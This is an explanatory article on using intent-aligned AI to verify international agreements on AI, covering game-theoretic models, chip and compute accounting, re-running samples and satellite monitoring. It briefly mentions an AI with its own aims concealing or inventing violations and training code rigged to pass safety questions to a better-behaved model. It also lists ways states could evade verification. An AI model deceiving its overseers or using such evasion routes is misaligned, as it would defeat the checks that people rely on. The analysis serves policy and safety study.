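# Using intent-aligned AI to verify and enforce agreements on AI

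## What is intent-aligned AI, and why might it make agreements easier to keep?

Intent-aligned AI, also called controllable AI, tries to do what its principal (the person, company or state it serves) wants. Rival companies and states are developing AI that could bring large economic and military advantages, and some of their leaders have begun to talk about limiting or pacing the work. Any agreement to do so, whether an informal pledge between two firms or a treaty between governments, needs verification, meaning the processes by which one party becomes confident that another is keeping the rules. Some argue that controllable AI would make such agreements harder to keep, while others argue that it would supply the means of verification they have always lacked.

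### What intent alignment covers

Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) defines an AI as aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the AI's motives, not its skill. In his example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is still aligned, even though the operator prefers oranges. An aligned system can also make moral errors or overlook a harmful side effect. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same property.

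LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* uses a stricter definition, under which an intent-aligned agent reliably acts as its principal intended, and describes achieving this as an unsolved technical problem. The stricter definition is the one that matters for agreements, because a monitor that tries to do what its principal intended but misreads the evidence is of little use. The case for AI verification therefore depends on systems that are both willing and competent, which nobody can yet build reliably.

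Intent alignment differs from alignment to law, to morality or to humanity as a whole. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguished an agent that follows instructions from one that follows a person's intentions, desires or values. He thought there might be reasons to limit the role of intentions, however well an AI follows them. One such reason is that intentions can be bad. A government that means to break a treaty could use an intent-aligned AI to help it do so and hide the breach. Even perfectly intent-aligned systems could work towards opposing ends if they served hostile governments.

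O'Keefe, in *Law-Following AI 1*, proposed a different target: an AI that obeys a defined set of human rules whether or not its principal wants it to, even where breaking them would be useful. An article in Lawfare contrasts such systems with "AI henchmen". This work is part of a wider field called *legal alignment*, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) includes international law among the bodies of law that designers could select. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that legal systems are plural and can conflict. This is a serious problem between rival states, each of which would presumably build its AI to follow its own law. A treaty-following agent obeys its principal except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. It avoids some of the problem because both sides have signed the same text.

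### The worry and the reply to it

While nobody knows how to control very capable AI, every developer runs some risk of building a system that harms its maker along with everyone else. That risk gives rivals a shared reason to hold back. If the control problem were solved, that reason would disappear, while the benefit of building such AI first would stay the same or grow. A state that trusts its own AI to obey has less to fear from racing. It also has more reason to fear a rival's AI, which will obey the rival. On this view, success in alignment research, though good in itself, could remove the main reason states have to keep an agreement.

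*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the worry partial formal support. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (a race). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither firm gains by abandoning) has both firms racing. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria. At high risk, only pacing is. An alignment advance that only makes disaster less likely therefore pushes the firms towards racing.

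The same model has a second dial, though, and it turns the other way. Firms that pace move forward at the speed of the safety threshold, so faster safety work makes restraint cheaper. Starting from the threshold, pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*),

where *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Take *α* − *β* = 0.10 for illustration. With safety advancing at half of full speed, the hazard has to be at least 0.05 per unit of time; at nine tenths of full speed, 0.01 is enough. Better alignment research would plausibly lower the hazard and raise *g* together, and which effect wins depends on numbers that nobody has. Nor does fast safety work guarantee restraint: Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost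 the maximum speed. Their players are profit-seeking firms, although they think the results might carry over to the United States and China.

According to the opposing argument, control changes not only what rivals want but also what they can check and enforce. Shulman and Armstrong made an early form of this argument in a 2011 extended abstract comparing a possible AI arms race with the nuclear one. They argued that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than from nuclear treaties, because merely developing a sufficiently advanced AI could endanger everyone, through an accident or the military dominance of whoever got there first. Shulman had already discussed the claim that competition between jurisdictions would defeat any attempt to regulate advanced AI in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009).

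It then lists three barriers to an agreement on AI. First, AI has so many other uses that any restriction would sacrifice large benefits and be politically hard to defend. Second, nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so verification would require highly intrusive monitoring of scientists and machines across whole countries. Third, the parties can punish a nuclear violation after the fact, but a state that secretly set off an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway process in which AI systems design ever better successors) might be strong enough to withstand sanctions.

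After listing these difficulties, Shulman and Armstrong suggest that they might become tractable "thanks to early AI systems". In the scenario behind this remark, early systems cause no catastrophe but give some powers a decisive advantage, and those powers then enforce safety rules on everybody else and take the following steps slowly. Enforcement by a winner offers little to a state that expects to lose, and the scenario leaves open how to keep a bargain while the two sides are still roughly equal.

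A version that does without a winner needs AI to do one or more of four jobs:

- **monitoring** a rival from outside, by working through more imagery, records and other traces than human analysts could;
- **inspection** from inside, in which an AI inspector examines a party's data, code, models or facilities and reports on compliance, ideally passing on nothing else;
- **bound agents**, which refuse an order from their own government if it would breach a treaty;
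- **checkable promises**, whose future performance the other side can confirm in advance, for example by reading the program that will carry them out.

Intent alignment matters to all four because an AI with its own aims could conceal a violation or invent one. But knowing that an AI is intent-aligned doesn't tell a rival whose intentions it serves, and the rival will want to know that before believing the AI's reports.

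### Why rivals break agreements that would benefit both

The obvious obstacle to keeping an agreement is secrecy. If either side can cheat without the other noticing, each has a reason to cheat and expects the other to do the same. Economists call this problem hidden action. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities before deploying them.

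Secrecy is only one obstacle to agreements. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when fighting destroys things that both could have kept. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 1, A would win a war with probability *w*, and fighting would destroy 0.1 of value for each side. If *w* is 0.5, each expects 0.4 from a war, so both would do better with any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. To explain war well, we have to identify what stops them from agreeing on such a settlement.

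Fearon found two convincing answers. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and a motive to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan could not convince Russia that its army was better than Russia supposed just by saying so, because Russia had no reason to believe it, and explaining how it planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

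The other answer is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain but at least one would later have a reason to break it. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. With no sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeated dealings often support cooperation, but they do not help here because whoever is betrayed does not live to retaliate.

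A first-strike advantage has the same effect between states. In the example above, suppose A wins with probability 0.7 if it attacks and only 0.3 if it waits for B to attack. A will now accept no less than 0.6, and B will leave A no more than 0.4. No settlement is stable, even though both sides would still rather settle than fight. This happens whenever striking first changes a side's probability of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war (here, 0.4 compared with 0.2). Fearon doubted that this extreme case occurs often, and thought that first-strike advantages more commonly narrow the range of possible agreements, which makes other disputes worse.

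He gave more weight to preventive war. A rising state may sincerely prefer peace and still be unable to promise that it will not press its advantage once it is stronger. Let A's chance of winning rise from *w*₁ now to *w*₂ in the next period and stay there, let *δ* be the weight each side puts on the next period relative to this one, and let *c* be B's cost of war. B attacks now if

*δw*₂ − *w*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

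With *δ* = 0.9 and a rise from 0.3 to 0.8, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is *c* divided by 100. B therefore attacks unless the war would cost it more than 42 times what the disputed prize yields in one period. The prize's entire discounted value is only 10 times that yield. B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because anyone is misinformed.

A lead in AI could produce such a shift. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to the period before one state builds superintelligence and concludes that both, especially the commitment problem, add to the risk of a pre-emptive war. Fearon's analysis also offers some hope, because a rising state can have an incentive to limit or give away the sources of its new strength if doing so may spare it an attack. A verified slowdown in AI would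 be such a limit, but it would have to hold for as long as the leading side could otherwise pull away, which is harder than detecting one violation.

### Why arms control is rare

States seldom address the problem of hidden action by letting a rival's inspectors verify their compliance. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off, in which access sufficient to prove compliance can also reveal secrets or military weaknesses. For example, an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how best to attack it.

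In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can watch. There must be enough openness that the arming state expects its rival to catch and punish a secret programme, but not so much that the watching state, having learned what it has, would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the arming state can safely allow, no agreement exists.

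Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the other side's response. Under perfect monitoring, a cheater gets nothing it could not have had without a deal, and both sides save the cost of an arms race while the deal lasts. Monitoring does not have to be perfect for the result to hold. This is probably the best theoretical reason to be interested in AI inspectors, because a device that reported compliance and revealed nothing else would remove the trade-off.

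The result depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that the periods between observations are short, so little arming can happen in any one of them. That assumption may not hold for AI. Shulman and Armstrong feared that a secret project could get so far ahead so quickly that it would be discovered too late.

The historical evidence comes from three settings, the first of which is Iraq. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors, and American officials took this as a sign of guilt, though Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The disputes were mainly over access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and keeping him alive. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, so full transparency would have helped his enemies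 find him. Coe and Vaynman argue that the resulting partial transparency contributed to the 2003 war.

Between the two world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were built in the open, where ordinary spies could count them, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required on-site inspections. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". AI is more like aircraft than battleships, at least in having civilian uses.

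The trade-off eased in one Cold War case. In talks on intermediate-range missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators asked for access to only one production facility and devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. The two sides then agreed to a treaty. Of all the episodes, this comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the two powers and the missiles were the same but the inspections differed. However, Soviet leaders had also revised their view of what inspectors could learn, so the sensor was not the only reason for the treaty.

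Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure includes all the arming in the races where they found the trade-off at work. It is harder to say how much of that arming the trade-off caused, because that depends on inferring motives from records, and the Soviet records are thinner than the American ones.

One way to verify an agreement is better sensing, which lets a state rely on what it can see for itself, as spy satellites did for some Cold War agreements. Another is a third-party monitor that has full access but reports only whether the rules were kept. Both sides then have to believe that the monitor is impartial and that the other side has not infiltrated it. Both doubts remain if an AI replaces the human inspectors.

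### The compliance condition

Simple algebra shows how good the monitoring must be. Suppose a party gains *G* if it cheats and nobody finds out, and loses *L* if its rival catches it in time, with both amounts measured against keeping the agreement. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. Compliance pays when this is zero or less, so that the expected penalty *pL* is at least as large as the expected gain (1 − *p*)*G*. Rearranged, the compliance condition is

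*p* ≥ *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%, because at that level the expected gain and the expected penalty are both 7.5. A monitor that catches one violation in four would be just good enough.

The required chance of detection depends only on the ratio of *G* to *L*. If control over AI triples the prize to 30 and the penalty stays at 30, the required chance doubles to 50%. At a prize of 90, it is 75%. If the prize is 30 and the penalty rises to 90, it returns to 25%. The worry about intent alignment is that it raises *G*, and the reply is that it raises *p*, and perhaps *L* as well, by more than enough to compensate.

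The faster a violation pays off, the better monitoring must be to catch it in time. A violation that takes ten months to pay off gives the other side ten months to notice it. If each month brings an independent chance of discovery, about 2.8% a month is enough to give the required 25% chance of catching it in time. If AI speeds up research so that the same violation pays off in two months, the monitor needs about 13.4% a month. Faster research can therefore undo an agreement even if the prize and the penalty stay the same.

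The condition assumes that a party weighs average gains against average losses, knows roughly what they are, and believes that its rival will impose the penalty. It leaves out false alarms, though Coe and Vaynman note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as they grow more likely, because a party that complies may be punished anyway. It also leaves out the risk that the cheater's own project ends in an accident, which would be a further reason not to cheat and would lower the threshold. Their model includes a fuller version of the condition, in which the penalty is the loss of the deal's benefits, so an agreement that offers its members little gives them little to lose by cheating.

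### Pledges and talks in 2026

Public commitments on AI have so far fallen well short of anything this arithmetic would apply to. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading firms. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need, which the letter treats as still to be built.

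*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on 26 September that the two governments would hold talks by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which closely match in substance. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communication about AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after President Trump's preferred word for AI, while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Neither of the quoted passages mentions a limit on either side's work.

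On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, planned alongside the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them subject to human judgment. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

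## What can be checked about a rival's AI work without relying on AI?

Rival states could check much of each other's AI work with human inspectors, power meters, customs records and ordinary software. An AI inspector would be worth having only if it caught more violations than these methods, or as many while exposing fewer secrets.

### Which limits leave physical traces

An agreement might limit large training runs, undeclared data centres, dangerous deployments or the use of AI to automate AI research. Data centres are the easiest to observe. They draw power and give off heat, and their builders have to buy and often import specialised chips, which leaves financial and customs records (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, 2024). A large training run, which Daley calls "a reasonably visible industrial event" in *Proving the Negative* (2026),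 also leaves evidence before the model is finished.

Deployment is harder to observe. Serving a model to the public takes many chips, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a deployment may not have to be large to be dangerous. Automated AI research could occupy a whole data centre and still look from outside like any other use of a finished model. If the developer keeps the results to itself, rivals also see few economic or scientific signs of the work.

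All this work runs on chips, so the main proposals start by tracking them. Electricity has too many other uses to serve as a measure of AI work, and algorithms and data take up too little space to find. AI chips are specialised, and fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). This approach misses small projects. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months.

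### Counting the chips

Suppose two states agree to declare any training run above a certain size. Each first registers where its AI chips are and who owns them. Inspectors then visit the data centres, compare a random sample of chips with the register, and install cameras and monitored gates to detect any chips being removed. Nuclear treaties are a precedent for this kind of joint monitoring.

Scher and Thiergart advise tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for suspicious buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. New chips would be fairly easy to track, but the several million that already exist would be harder because nobody has tracked them centrally.

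Servers around the world could also estimate each chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply. But the chip proves its identity with a secret key, so anyone who extracts the key can make a device somewhere else answer in its place.

A successful count establishes that the declared chips exist and have stayed where they should be. It leaves open what they are computing.

### Accounting for the chips' time

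The next step is compute accounting, in which the verifier checks that the declared work explains nearly all the computing that the chips could have done. The operator keeps a log of every job. In one version that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier works out

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves in practice.

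Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 1,000 hours, or 10 million chip-hours, and one unit of work is the most that one chip can do in an hour. The operator declares jobs worth 4 million units. At 40% utilisation, those jobs took all 10 million chip-hours. But if the operator's engineers had secretly reached 50%, the jobs took only 8 million, leaving 2 million for undeclared work. A cautious verifier would therefore assume 50%, but then an honest operator that had reached only 40% would be unable to account for a fifth of its chip-hours.

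Utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. The verifier could help a slow operator reach the assumed speed, but this would give technology to a rival. Power meters would provide a second estimate, but the energy a chip uses per operation also varies with the job and the chip's temperature. Baker and colleagues conclude that outside measurements suit an agreement only while it can tolerate a fairly small amount of undeclared work.

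Some checks don't need the log. Chips training a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside, to hinder large training runs while still allowing text answers. Inspectors could confirm the wiring without seeing any code. However, the restriction would hamper permitted work with images or video, and a new training method that needed less communication could make it ineffective.

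### Re-running a sample

A log that accounts for every hour could still be false, so the verifier repeats part of the declared work on hardware that both sides trust. Developers save snapshots of a model as they train it. The verifier picks pairs of neighbouring snapshots at random, reruns the training from the earlier one with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the later one. For a model already in use, the verifier repeats a random selection of requests and compares the answers. Exact matches are unlikely because chips introduce some randomness, but Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which this variation was small compared with the discrepancies that revealed a false record.

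Random sampling works well against a cheat who falsifies even a modest share of the log. If a fraction *f* of the logged work is a false record covering an illicit job, and the verifier re-runs *n* independently chosen pieces, the chance of catching at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. It is nearly the same whether the log lists ten thousand jobs or a million. The earlier example of the compliance condition needed only a 25% chance, which takes 29 re-runs. Smaller violations are much harder to catch. If *f* falls to 0.1%, 300 re-runs give a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000.

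These figures assume that every false piece fails the test. If half of them pass, 300 re-runs catch a 1% violation about 78% of the time. Detection is even less likely if the falsehood is confined to one piece. Baker and colleagues describe an attack that does this by joining the records of separate, genuine training runs so that they look like one. Every piece reproduces correctly except the one at the join, which 300 samples from a log of 100,000 pieces would find 0.3% of the time. The remedy is to run a test that takes little computation on every piece, such as a search for sudden jumps in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

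Re-running a sample of jobs can test only what is in the log. It catches invented work but not jobs the operator left out, so it has to be combined with compute accounting, which catches the missing work.

Re-running also needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, because the operator has to submit its code and model. Scher and Thiergart think these could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons, so re-running is subject to the transparency-security trade-off.

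### Searching for undeclared sites

To find chips it doesn't know about, the verifier can look for gaps in the records that track chips from factory to destruction, and for unexplained power use, imports or payments. It can also use satellite images and public information to identify places to inspect. Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each of these methods. A state could build underground, pump the heat into a lake, put the data centre inside a power plant, buy through shell companies or rely on older chips.

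The people working on a secret AI project are harder to hide than the heat from its data centres. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini. If 50 people know of a secret project and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With 10 people, the chance is 18%. The true chances may be much lower, because colleagues don't decide independently and a state can choose loyal staff and watch them. Automation will probably reduce the number of people who have to know, although people would still build and maintain the data centres.

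A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that there are no hidden sites. A cheat will choose whichever route is least likely to be discovered, so the chance of catching one depends on the weakest check. If re-running catches 95% of false records but the search finds only 20% of hidden sites, a cheat has roughly a 20% chance of being caught, which is too low even for the 25% threshold.

Governments, rather than engineers, have to decide how much doubt they can accept. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

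### How soon the checks could be ready

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme requires purpose-built devices in data centres and a separate data centre, verified by both sides, for private computations. The five-year estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training across many small sites at little cost and that algorithms may improve rapidly.

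Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful. They think that states could probably verify many agreements even if the need arose very soon, because physical access can often make up for missing technology. They also say that most of the methods they review need years of research first. Their estimates for individual methods are:

| Method | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Chip register and physical counts | Under 1 year |
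| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves data centres | Under 2 years |
| Locating chips by signal delay | 2 to 4 years |
| Secure monitoring processor fitted beside existing chips | 1 to 2 years to develop, then about 1 year to produce and install |
| Secure mechanisms built into new chips | At least 2 years, then over 1 year to replace most of the existing stock |

The two reports disagree less than they seem to. Counting chips could begin soon, while checking what those chips compute would take years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team produced Scher and Thiergart's report, makes the same distinction in its March 2026 *Summary*. It describes inspections as possible almost immediately and tamper-proof chips as still to be developed.

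Baker and colleagues give no dates. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover the whole chain:

- security features built into AI chips;
- network taps, which read the data passing between chips;
- sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence work.

States could start on the last three at short notice, though nobody knows how reliable they would be against a determined government. The technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until researchers solve many problems. Built-in chip security is the clearest example. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate devices avoid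 some of this difficulty because their makers can design them for security alone, but states might need millions of them.

The three reports are not independent confirmations, because Miles Brundage contributed to both Baker's and Harack's, and Scher is also one of Harack's co-authors. All three rest mainly on analysis and expert opinion, since engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the equipment. The time estimates assume serious effort, so they do not run from the date of publication. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the problems they list were receiving little or no work.

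### What remains beyond these checks

Re-running a job confirms that the declared code produces the declared result, but the code itself may be deceptive. One program could appear to train a model while copying in weights prepared earlier. Another could pass questions about safety to a different, better-behaved model. Re-running either program would still produce the declared result. The verifier can require training code to follow a standard structure, in which each change to the weights comes from a calculation of how to reduce the model's errors. This leaves fewer ways to deceive, but somebody still has to understand the rest of the program, because fixed tests can only detect tricks that their designers foresaw.

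The purpose of an experiment is harder to establish. Training a model to find flaws in software might help a state defend its own networks or attack someone else's. The power draw, the chip-hours and the results of re-running the training could be identical in both cases. If the agreement limits automated AI research, the verifier would have to know what question the system was working on and what its owner meant to do with the answer.

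The most serious gap is progress that needs little computing. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given capability every year, a capability that first required a training run at the limit would need a run only one eighth that size after three years. Daley notes that a run that complies with the limit could then produce the system the limit was meant to prevent. A finished model can also gain abilities when its owner lets it reason for longer, which involves no new training run to declare. Baker and colleagues accept that limits on computing can't stay effective indefinitely, but value them for giving states time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences.

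Human experts could read the code and question the researchers, but they would remember the rival's secrets when they left. Baker and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of AI auditors, which could devise new tests during an audit and have their memories erased afterwards. They think it is unclear when AI systems will be capable and reliable enough to do this. An AI auditor could also judge only the work it was allowed to see, so it would not make a small undeclared project any easier to find.

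## How does AI improve monitoring from outside?

A state that suspects a rival of running a hidden data centre can look for it without the rival's permission. It can check satellite and thermal images, track power use and imports, intercept messages, and follow what the rival's researchers publish or abruptly stop publishing. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, calls this unilateral monitoring. She argues that an agreement that relies on it alone avoids the transparency-security trade-off, because the watching state collects only what it could have collected without the agreement.

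Data for monitoring from outside is plentiful. By April 2021, nearly 1,000 nanosatellites, weighing 1 to 10 kilograms each, were in orbit, and companies and universities owned about 80% of them. Vaynman describes intelligence agencies as having too much information, so that their main constraint is analysts' time. AI could help most by reducing the time analysts need to spend on this information.

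### From scattered traces to a suspicion

Most simply, AI lets analysts cover more sites and documents. Analysts tend to watch the places they already suspect, but a vision model can compare each new image of every industrial site in a country with the previous one and pass on only the images that show a change. Language models can translate and sort planning notices, tenders, shipping records and scientific papers in more languages than a team of analysts is likely to read.

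AI can also link signals that mean little separately. Suppose 1 site in 100 hides banned work, and an unexplained rise in power use is three times as common at those sites as at others. Such a rise lifts the chance of a violation from 1% to only about 3%. Now suppose the same site has also imported cooling equipment without explanation, and nearby AI researchers have stopped publishing. If each of these signs is also three times as common at violating sites, the chance rises to 27/(27 + 99), or about 21%.

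That figure assumes that the three signs are independent. They may not be, because a legal new data centre would also draw more power, import cooling equipment and bind its researchers to secrecy. A model that multiplied the three signs together would then greatly overstate the probability of a violation.

AI can also speed up detection. A large data centre takes many months to build, so satellites have plenty of chances to photograph it. Any delay in noticing it is more likely to come from a backlog of unexamined images than from a lack of images. AI can reduce the backlog, though it can't make satellites pass over more often.

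### Nuclear plants and missile bases

Some of the best-documented practice comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In 2021 it maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. The cameras are inside the plants with the host's consent, so this is not outside monitoring, but inspectors face the same problem of finding a few important events in a mass of images. *Deep Learning for Video Surveillance Review* adds that a growing number of facilities need near-real-time analysis, which is hard to achieve with existing procedures.

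At power plants with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design, operators move used fuel in heavy casks from cooling ponds to dry storage. Inspectors have to find those movements in the footage, which is especially laborious. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes how an IAEA team trained neural networks to recognise these movements. The software marks each suspected movement and partly fills in a report for an inspector to check. In tests, its accuracy was "far superior" to that of the motion-detection software that inspectors normally use. But motion detection is easy to improve on, since it responds to almost anything that moves. The networks also had to recognise a known object in a familiar setting, which is easier than finding an undeclared building that its owner has tried to disguise.

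The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, which summarizes a January 2025 workshop with 30 outside experts, describes AI as already useful for sorting footage and public information. It also concludes that AI cannot replace analysts and inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state has complied, partly because language models give plausible but false answers. Models have improved since the workshop, so that objection may have weakened, but the agency needs to keep humans responsible for its findings however good the models are. The summary also advises the agency to develop its own tests for satellite-image analysis, to see how models perform under the conditions it faces.

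A more ambitious plan would use satellites to verify limits on nuclear weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, this left no treaty cap on such weapons for the first time since 1972. Three months earlier, the federation had published *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), which proposes an interim agreement that would keep the old limits. Satellites would replace on-site inspections, which Russia was unwilling to allow.

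Under Morić and Korda's plan for monitoring heavy bombers, radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would image each air base. An AI system would detect and classify the aircraft and count the nuclear bombers. When the weather cleared, the system would direct sharper optical satellites to read a code painted on each bomber. Inspectors at home would then compare the codes with the other side's declaration. Morić and Korda illustrate the radar step with images of Dyagilevo, a Russian air base, in which an algorithm detected and classified airplanes and helicopters. An example from one base can't establish how often the software would miss a bomber or mistake another aircraft for one.

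Missile silos are easier to detect because they are so large. Digging one for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Over two months in 2021, several teams of private analysts disclosed the construction of hundreds of new silos in northern China. Loading a missile is quicker, taking about 12 hours for the Russian SS-18 by one estimate, so satellites would have to pass more often than that to be sure of seeing it.

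Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, yet in January 2025 American officials still assessed "with high confidence" that it had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring could have detected a significant violation. It is weaker evidence than a detected violation would be, because a period of apparent compliance doesn't show what the satellites would have missed. The officials could also draw on other kinds of secret intelligence.

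Much of the plan needs the watched state's help. That state would have to paint the codes, open silo doors when a satellite passes and expose the front of selected missiles so the other side could count the objects inside. Morić and Korda call these arrangements "cooperative technical means" and accept that satellites without such cooperation give less confidence than on-site inspections. Even with this cooperation, a satellite couldn't distinguish a nuclear warhead from a decoy.

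### False alarms

Wider coverage has a cost, because a system that examines more sites will wrongly flag more of them. Let *p* be the share of sites that violate the agreement, *s* the share of violators that the system catches and *f* the share of compliant sites that it wrongly flags. The chance that a flagged site really is a violator is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose the monitor scans 10,000 sites, 100 (1%) of which violate the agreement. It catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags 5% of the compliant sites. It therefore flags 90 violators and 495 compliant sites, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct. The table shows how that share changes with the system.

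| System | Violators flagged | Compliant sites flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Catches every violator | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Wrongly flags 0.5% instead of 5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
| Adds a second, independent check with the original error rates | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Adds a second check that repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 81 | about 248 | 25% |

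Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few violators. A second check reduces false alarms, though it raises the number of missed violators from 10 to 19. The chance of detection is still far above the 25% that the compliance condition required in the earlier example.

The benefit of a second check depends on the two checks failing for different reasons. Two vision models trained on the same satellite images would probably misjudge the same warehouses. An electricity record or a customs declaration is a better second check on an image, although a legal data centre could still look suspicious in all three. In Morić and Korda's plan for bombers, the optical image is a second check on the radar image, and a painted code is hard to confuse with the shape of an aircraft.

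Even the original system would help inspectors decide where to look. Inspecting all 585 flagged sites would find 90 violators, while inspecting 585 random sites would find about 6. But a flag would be a poor basis for an accusation, because a state with 100 compliant sites would have a 99% chance of at least one false flag. Even after the independent second check, that chance would be about 22%. If a rival punished every flag, the state would gain little by complying.

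### Better monitoring is also better spying

Vaynman argues that better monitoring does not always make agreements easier. For example, a system that tracks mobile missiles well enough to count them can also be used to target them. She rates four technologies by their likely effect on arms control and concludes that small satellites make agreements more likely and AI makes them less likely, even though she expects AI to help states monitor others without their consent.

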